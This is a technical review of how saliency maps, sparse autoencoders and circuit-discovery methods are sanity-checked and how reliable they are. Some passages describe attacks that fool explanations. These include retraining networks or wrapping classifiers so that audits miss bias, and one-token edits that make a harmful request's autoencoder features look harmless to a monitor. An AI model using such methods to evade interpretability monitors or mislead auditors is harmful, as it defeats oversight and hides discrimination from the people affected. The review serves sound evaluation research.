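Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps with the output of an edge detector, an image filter that marks sharp changes in brightness. The filter uses no network or training data, yet its output closely resembles some saliency maps, especially those from guided backpropagation. Because edges trace an object's outline, a viewer who knows the label can easily mistake them for the features the network used to classify the image.

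A network with one layer shows how edges can get into a map. It slides a single 3 × 3 filter $w$ over a grey image, applies ReLU at each position and adds up the results:

$$S(x)=\sum_{i,j}\text{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU unit is active and 0 where it is not. Away from the border of the image, the gradient at a pixel is

$$\frac{\partial S}{\partial x_{ij}}=\sum_{k=-1}^{1}\sum_{m=-1}^{1}a_{i+k,\,j+m}\,w_{km}$$

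The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. Within an area of uniform brightness, the filter gives the same result everywhere, so these units are either all active or all inactive, and the gradient is the same across the area. Near an edge, some units can be active and others inactive, which gives a different gradient. This doesn't depend on training, so a filter with random weights also produces an outline.

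The outline is still the correct gradient of this small network, so an edge-like map doesn't prove that a method ignores the network. Adebayo and colleagues suggest only that something similar may happen in deeper networks, and in Inception v3 the simple gradient maps did change when the weights changed.

### Guided backpropagation reconsidered

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue that the choice of images may have biased the test against guided backpropagation. An MNIST image contains only a digit. A correct map for a trained network highlights the digit, but an untrained network may respond to the digit too, so the two maps can agree even if the method depends on the network. Many ImageNet photographs also show a single object in the centre.

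Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use only part of the picture. In one task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, they added a rectangle or a circle to some of the digits, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the addition. They also joined small ImageNet photographs in pairs, with only one photograph in each pair determining the label. In each case, guided backpropagation gave visibly different maps for trained and random networks. In the tasks with two objects, it highlighted the object that was relevant to the label.

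The evidence consists of example maps, but a few clear cases are enough to refute the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the network. For ordinary photographs of single objects, a user still can't tell from a guided backpropagation map whether the network has learned anything. Yona and Greenfeld accept that an explanation should depend on the model, but they worry that the test may be too weak for choosing between methods, because both simple gradients and guided backpropagation pass it on the new tasks.

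In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that a different kind of test, occlusion, reverses the ranking. They replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image, one after another, with a blurred copy and recorded how far the network's confidence fell. A faithful map should give its highest scores to the regions whose loss lowers confidence most. On three networks and 1,000 ImageNet images, guided backpropagation and several variants of LRP did substantially better than simple gradients and integrated gradients.

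Binder and colleagues acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that altering the images in other ways would give other results. Blurring also removes edges in particular, so an edge map might do fairly well on this test without using the network at all. The disagreement still needs an explanation, and Binder and colleagues offer two.

The first concerns SSIM, the structural similarity index, which Adebayo and colleagues had used alongside rank correlation. For matching patches $A$ and $B$ of two maps, it takes a factor that compares their average scores, which never exceeds 1, and multiplies it by

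$$\frac{2\,\text{Cov}(A,B)+c}{\text{Var}(A)+\text{Var}(B)+c}$$

where $c$ is a constant. For two patches of unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero, so the whole product is close to zero if $c$ is small. The test treats low similarity as a good result, so pure noise gets an excellent one. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which gives gradient methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

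The other explanation is that randomizing from the top leaves much of the computation in place. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no later layer can respond to it, whatever its weights. Strong signals from the lower layers also tend to stay dominant. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a neuron, and every unit in one group is at least ten times as active as any unit in the other. If the weights are random and the stronger group's contribution is positive, Binder and colleagues' theorem implies that the weaker group contributes more at most about 3% of the time.

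Some networks also have skip connections, which copy signals past a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomized a single layer of one such network, ResNet-34, the network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained clearly correlated with the original scores. A faithful map should change little then, and a method whose map changes a lot may simply be noisy.

Binder, Weber and colleagues conclude that the test can show whether random weights affect a map at all, but can't rank the methods that pass. In the published version (2023), they add that tuning an explanation method to do well on the test may select for noise.

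### Revised tests

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2024), Hedström, Weber and colleagues tried to repair the weight test. In one version, they averaged each map over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing maps, and randomized the layers from the bottom up. The averaging made gradient methods look worse, as expected, but the effect was modest. The largest difference in SSIM between methods shrank from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18.

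Their other version doesn't compare maps pixel by pixel. It sorts the scores of a map into bins and computes the entropy $\xi$ of the resulting histogram, which is high when the scores are spread evenly over the bins. The result is the relative rise in entropy once all the weights are random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map of the random network. A method that always returns the same kind of noise gets about zero instead of the top score. However, a histogram doesn't record positions, so a map that moves to a different object can also get zero. The test also relies on the assumption that a faithful map of a random network should be disorderly. The one-layer network above is a counterexample, since its correct gradient is a tidy outline. No method was consistently best across four combinations of network and dataset.

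The original test remains in use. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists it as a measure of fidelity. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to VGG16 as a complementary check while citing the objections of Binder and colleagues. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* calls the tests necessary but not sufficient. Passing them is necessary only when the randomization changes what the network computes, because otherwise a faithful map need not change.

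### The same predictions with a different explanation

Random weights ruin a network's predictions. A developer who wants to mislead an auditor needs a network that predicts as before but has different maps. Heo, Joo and Moon (2019), in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, produced such networks by training existing ones a little further. They minimised

$$\mathcal{L}_C+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_F$$

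where $\mathcal{L}_C$ penalises wrong labels, $\mathcal{L}_F$ penalises maps that miss the attacker's goal, and $\lambda$ sets the balance.

One attack aimed to make the map highlight the frame of the picture, whatever the picture shows. With Grad-CAM, it succeeded on 82% to 97% of 10,000 ImageNet images, depending on the network. Across all the attacks, accuracy fell by between 0.2 and 3.1 percentage points, a drop that an auditor without the original network would be unlikely to notice. The attacks don't alter the images, so they also work on pictures the attacker has never seen. Swapping the map for an elephant with the map for a fire engine was harder. With LRP, the swap worked on about 95% of test pictures for VGG19, a third for ResNet50 and none for DenseNet121.

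The extra training might have changed what the network relies on, in which case the new maps would be right. Heo and colleagues checked this on a manipulated DenseNet121. Disturbing pixels in the order given by the original map hurt the manipulated network's predictions about as much as the original network's. Disturbing them in the order given by the new map hurt the manipulated network's predictions less than choosing pixels at random. The new Grad-CAM maps therefore did not show what the predictions depended on, although Grad-CAM passes the randomization tests.

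Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, explain why this is possible with the example of a bank. The bank scores loan applicants by gender (1 for men, −1 for women) and income, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 after scaling, so the gradient exposes the discrimination. The bank then adds the tax each applicant pays, which is always 40% of income. For every applicant, 0.4 × income − tax is zero, so the bank can add a thousand times this quantity without changing any decision:

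$$0.9\,\text{gender}+0.1\,\text{income}+1000\,(0.4\,\text{income}-\text{tax})$$

The weights are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and −1,000 for tax. Gender seems negligible, although it decides as much as before.

The new gradient is correct, because the score would jump if someone's income rose while their tax stayed the same, although no such applicant exists. Real images also occupy only a small part of the space of possible pixel values, because neighbouring pixels vary together. Data constrain a network's slope only along the directions in which the data vary. The slope can change along every other direction without affecting predictions on real data, and most of the gradient map consists of components along those directions.

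Anders and colleagues prove this for data that lie on a smooth surface with $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$ pixel values. For any classifier with bounded slopes and any target map, there is another classifier that has identical outputs on that surface and a gradient map within a mean squared error of $d/D$ of the target, once both maps are suitably scaled. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists, but not that a given network can learn it. In experiments on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, though, they trained networks whose maps displayed the number 42, and accuracy changed by only about 0.2%.

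Anders and colleagues propose keeping only the part of the gradient that lies along the directions in which the data vary. In the bank example, this gives both versions the same weights, about 0.90 for gender, 0.09 for income and 0.03 for tax, so the discrimination is visible again. For images, these directions must first be estimated. This took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for CIFAR-10, and the researchers expect ImageNet to be difficult and to require a lot of computation.

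Methods that don't use gradients can be fooled in a related way. LIME and SHAP change an input's features many times, record the model's outputs and fit a linear model to them, whose weights serve as the explanation. Many of the altered inputs look unlike any real case. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) exploits this by putting a wrapper around a biased classifier, without retraining it. The wrapper sends realistic inputs to the biased classifier and all others to a harmless one.

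They tested this on criminal records, crime figures for US communities and German credit applications, with biased classifiers that used only race or only gender. LIME ranked a harmless feature first for every test case in the two crime datasets and for 91% of the credit cases. The wrapper's predictions on real cases always matched the biased classifier's. With SHAP, the wrapper kept race or gender from ranking first in 84% to 100% of cases when the harmless classifier used a single feature. But it agreed with the biased classifier on only 75% to 91% of real cases, so its predictions kept only part of the bias.

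### Stability, dependence on the model and faithfulness

An edge detector ignores the network, so attacking the network's gradients or training it further cannot change the detector's output. For the same reason, it fails the weight randomization test. Simple gradients pass that test. They are easy to manipulate through the image or the weights, but they still measure local sensitivity exactly. A method that outputs new random noise on each run can also pass, although its maps explain nothing. Running it twice on the same network would reveal the problem, because the map would change even though the weights had not.

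Even a method that is both stable and dependent on the model can be useless. A program could use the network's weights as the seed of a random number generator and return the same resulting pattern for every image. Any change to the weights would replace the pattern, yet it would contain no information about which pixels mattered. An occlusion test would expose this, because hiding the highlighted pixels would hurt the network's performance no more than hiding others. But such tests rely on altered inputs, which Slack and colleagues designed their wrapper to recognise and treat differently.

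## Similar tests on tools for reading language models

Saliency maps score the parts of an input. Researchers use other tools to find out what a language model computes between input and output. Two common ones are sparse autoencoders, which rewrite the model's internal activity as a few active features that people can name, and circuit discovery, which looks for the part of the network that carries out a particular behaviour. Researchers have tested both much as they tested saliency maps, by making small changes to the input and by replacing learned weights with random numbers.

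### Sparse autoencoders

At each layer, a language model represents each token (a word or piece of a word) by a list of numbers, its activations $h$. A single number rarely has one clear meaning. A common hypothesis is that the model packs in more concepts than it has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a particular combination of the numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions:

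$$z=\phi(W_{enc}h+b_{enc}),\qquad \hat h=W_{dec}z+b_{dec}$$

The encoder turns $h$ into a much longer list $z$, and $\phi$ sets nearly all of its entries to zero. For Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, $h$ has 2,304 numbers and $z$ may have 73,728. The decoder rebuilds $h$ by adding up directions, one column of $W_{dec}$ for each nonzero entry. The encoder and decoder are trained to reconstruct $h$ accurately from few nonzero entries. Each entry of $z$ is a feature. To name a feature, researchers usually give another language model the texts on which it is most active and ask for a short label.

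### Changing one token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) adapted the image attack to these features in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*. They replaced or added a single token in short texts, mostly 5 to 30 tokens long, and measured the overlap between the most active features before and after the change. They tested two sizes of Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

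When the aim was only to change the features, overlap with the original text's features fell from 100% to roughly 20–30%. In a harder version, the altered text's features had to resemble those of a particular unrelated text, so that, for instance, a harmful request looked like a harmless one. The two texts shared fewer than 30% of their top features at the start (35% for the smallest model), and one token could nearly double that. Li and colleagues also tried to switch single features on or off, and succeeded for more than 60% of the features they chose, and for about 90% when the aim was to switch one off. A monitor that watches for a "harmful request" feature could therefore miss a request altered in this way.

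As a control, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read one fact from the model's own activations, such as whether a request is harmful. After the attack, the probe missed the fact at most 2.3 percentage points more often in eleven of twelve tests, and 4.5 points more often in the other. Li and colleagues conclude that the attacks barely alter the model's internal representations, but the control shows only that the attacks rarely stop the probe from reading that fact. The encoder's only input is $h$, so the features can change only if $h$ does. A probe that answers one yes-or-no question reads a single direction in $h$, and the activations may have moved a long way in others. Some of the new features may therefore reflect a real change in the model.

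The comparison with images has a further weakness. Nobody can see a change of 3% in a pixel's brightness, but everyone can see a changed word, and replacing "good" with "bad" reverses a film review. Li and colleagues deal with this by assumption. If $d_x$ is the number of tokens by which two texts differ and $d_c$ is the distance between their meanings, they assume that

$$L_1 d_x\le d_c\le L_2 d_x$$

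for some positive constants $L_1$ and $L_2$. Nothing here requires $L_2$ to be small, so one token may still change the meaning a great deal. The lower limit is wrong for paraphrases, which can differ in nearly every word and mean the same thing. Without the assumption, a large change in the features after one edit might be exactly what a good tool should show.

A second test avoids most of this problem. Li and colleagues had a language model replace one word with a synonym, and the overlap in active features with the original text fell to between 66% and 73%. The best targeted attacks made a text's features overlap with those of a completely unrelated text almost as much, within about 15 percentage points. But no synonym switched off any of the tracked features, which were the most active ones, so the changes were among weaker features. The full list of active features is therefore unstable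 even in ordinary use, while the strongest features are stable unless someone attacks them. This is a bigger problem for using the tool as a safeguard against hostile users than for using it to study cooperative ones. Li and colleagues say their results are not a verdict against sparse autoencoders, and they suggest using the attacks to filter out unreliable features.

### Autoencoders trained on random models

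Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the idea behind the randomization tests for saliency maps. They trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models, a family of open research models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. To score the features automatically, they had a language model write a label for each feature and then predict, from the label alone, which tokens activate it. A feature counts as interpretable if these predictions are accurate.

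In many settings, especially with the larger models, features from random models scored about as well as features from trained ones. But the score dropped to near chance in a control where Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's usual representation.

The probable reason is that text already has the structure an autoencoder looks for. Suppose that the activations are a sum of a few directions, $h=Dz$, with most entries of $z$ equal to zero. Multiplying by any weight matrix $W$, learned or random, gives

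$$Wh=(WD)z$$

which is again a sum of a few directions with the same $z$. Small experiments by Heap and colleagues suggest that random layers with nonlinear units preserve this structure too, and may even strengthen it. An autoencoder can then find features of the text in a model that has learned nothing, much as a random image network can put the edges of a photograph into a saliency map.

Heap and colleagues did separate the trained models from the random ones with a different measure, how widely each feature's activity is spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In random models it stayed low, because many features responded to just one or a few tokens. Such features are easy to label, so they score well.

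This result counts against the score, but Heap and colleagues do not claim that autoencoders fail to find anything learned in trained models. They changed their title to reflect this, from "Sparse autoencoders can interpret randomly initialized transformers" in an earlier version to one about the metrics in the version published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. Researchers who use the method reacted similarly. A contributor to the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* summarises replies from Adam Karvonen, Sam Marks and others as saying that the results are valid but are partly explained by the automatic labelling process. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the standard set of tests for autoencoders, and found that two of its scores should not be used at all and that the others are noisier and worse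 at telling autoencoders apart than researchers had assumed.

### Autoencoders with random parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised parts of the autoencoder. In one version they froze the decoder's directions at random values. In another they let each direction change, but kept its cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. In a third they froze the encoder's weights. They trained the rest of the autoencoder as usual.

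In their headline figures, the best of these versions scores 0.87 against a fully trained autoencoder's 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Probing tests whether a single feature can identify a concept such as positive sentiment, and guessing scores 0.50. Causal editing swaps feature values between prompts, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French.

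The figures for probing and editing come from different versions, as the results for one design on Gemma 2 2B show:

| Autoencoder | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder nearly frozen | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder frozen | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder frozen | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

None of the random versions matches the trained autoencoder on every test. Among them, the frozen decoder does best at probing, but probing uses the encoder's output, and the encoder was free to learn. The nearly frozen decoder does best at editing, but it also had room to learn a good deal. A direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can have a cosine of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that point, because $0.8^2+0.6^2=1$, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Over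 all models and designs, the trained autoencoder was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons for probing and 20 of 30 for editing, with only three training runs of each.

Still, a trained autoencoder and one with a frozen half differ by only a few hundredths on these scores, which is too small a gap to show that the features are real. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how autoencoders are evaluated, not judging the method itself, and recommend the random versions as a baseline that any new design should clearly beat.

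Their other experiment does count against the tool. They built artificial activations of 100 numbers from 3,200 known directions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each autoencoder the correct number of features to look for. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common. These three still explained about 71% of the variance in the activations, which researchers might take as a good sign. The fourth design, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features for each input, recovered 43%. When all directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%, so the task is solvable. A closely related design recovered only 3 of the 3,200 in the same test.

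The artificial features occur independently of each other, unlike real ones, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. TopK's advantage apparently doesn't carry over, since its partly random versions again came close to the trained one on real activations.

### Circuits that change with the data

Researchers describe a circuit by treating the model as a graph. The nodes are the model's components, mainly attention heads and the blocks between them, and the edges are the connections that carry one component's output to another. A circuit is a small set of edges that is supposed to carry out one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject.

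The usual way to find one is to compare a prompt $x$, such as "The book on the table", with an altered prompt $x'$, "The books on the table". Each edge $e$ gets a score:

$$S(e)=Y\big(x,M_e(x')\big)-Y\big(x,M_e(x)\big)$$

Here $M_e$ is the signal on the edge and $Y$ measures the output, for instance the model's preference for a singular verb. The score is the effect on $Y$ of giving that one edge the signal it would carry for the altered prompt. Researchers average the scores over many prompts and keep the edges with the strongest effects. Exact scores require a separate run for every edge, so most researchers use quick estimates from gradients. A leading method, EAP-IG, adapts integrated gradients to make these estimates.

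*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) measured how much the resulting circuits vary, using three standard tasks on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. The overlap between two circuits was defined as the number of edges in both divided by the number in at least one. When the prompts were redrawn at random from the same dataset, the average overlap was 0.561. Two circuits of equal size with that overlap share about 72% of their edges. The average was 0.790 with newly generated datasets and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was typically about half the mean when the score was computed exactly, and often exceeded the mean when it was estimated from gradients.

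Changing the settings of the method had a larger effect. On the instruction-tuned Llama model, overlap with the most typical circuit fell to 0.086 in one task and 0.071 in another. Both figures look worse than they are. The first is for circuits of 10 and 28 edges, which would have had an overlap of only 0.36 even if the larger had contained the smaller. The second is for circuits of 9 and 6 edges with one edge in common. Both of these circuits gave a different answer from the full model on at least 69% of prompts, so there is little reason to expect them to share many edges.

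Méloux and colleagues suggest that the estimates may be noisy, which more data or better methods could fix, or that several circuits may fit the behaviour equally well, which no amount of data would resolve. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap under redrawn prompts is above 0.8.

### Different circuits, same computation

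Later work in 2026 examined both causes. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits that look different also work differently. Their main task tested copying. After the sequence A B C D and some other words, the model is given A B C again and should predict D. They varied only how common the words were, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models.

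The circuits for rare and common words had different edges, but edges found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four models with more than 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal activations between the groups also left the computation intact. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the discovery method picks one of many interchangeable sets of edges.

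A negative finding like this is informative only if the test can detect a difference. They therefore trained small models to follow one of two rules, copying from the prompt or answering from memory, depending on a cue. In the six models where direct tests confirmed that the rules used different components, the same procedure detected the difference. It could still miss very small effects, or differences between features inside a component. The reply also doesn't vindicate every circuit in the earlier study, because the two used different discovery methods. At matched sizes, EAP-IG circuits recovered only 2–15% of the accuracy of the larger Pythia models, compared with 79–99% for the method that Bayat Makou and colleagues chose.

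Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced the variation to three sources. One is imprecise scoring. If $a_k$ is an activation at step $k$ of the path from the altered prompt to the original and $g_k$ is the gradient of the output with respect to it, EAP-IG calculates the first of these sums and their own method the second:

$$\frac{a_K-a_0}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\qquad\qquad\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}g_k\,(a_{k+1}-a_k)$$

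The first treats the activation as changing by the same amount at every step, while the second uses the actual changes. Circuits from different samples of prompts overlapped as much or more with the second.

Another source of variation is the evaluation of single prompts. The usual measure divides the circuit's error by the size of the effect in the full model, so it becomes very large when that effect is close to zero. Wu and colleagues consider this variation largely harmless.

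The third source, wording, worries them more. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the prompt templates fell into two groups whose circuits shared almost no edges. Wu and colleagues infer that models use different circuits for different phrasings, and that a complete circuit for a task may be out of reach. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrases, though Méloux and colleagues compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts. By the standard of Bayat Makou and colleagues, different edges alone don't prove different computations. But the difference mattered in one case that Wu and colleagues report. An intervention based on one prompt's circuit and meant to encourage plural verbs encouraged singular verbs in another prompt.

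### Certified circuits

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, extended their certification of pixels to circuits. They delete each example from the dataset with probability $p$, run any discovery method on what remains, and repeat this 1,000 times. As with pixels, a decision to include or exclude a component counts only if it would hold in more than a share $\tau$ of all such runs. They leave undecided components out of the circuit, and the remaining decisions can't change under any combination of up to

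$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples.

With the default settings for images, $p=0.6$ and $\tau=0.95$, $r$ is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Anani and colleagues reach radii of up to 59 with larger datasets, but the formula then requires each run to delete about 99% of the examples. Méloux and colleagues redrew a dataset at random, which leaves out about 37% of the examples. For a thousand prompts, that is about 370 examples, far beyond either radius.

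The certified circuits were also smaller. On GPT-2 small, they matched the accuracy of EAP-IG circuits with 58% fewer edges when the task was to identify the right person in a sentence, and 75% fewer when it was to compare years. This suggests that many of the unstable edges weren't needed.

The guarantee covers changes to the examples but not changes to the discovery method's settings, and changing those settings produced the lowest overlaps in the study by Méloux and colleagues. A stable circuit can still be wrong, as can a stable saliency map, so the evidence that these circuits explain anything comes from the separate accuracy tests.
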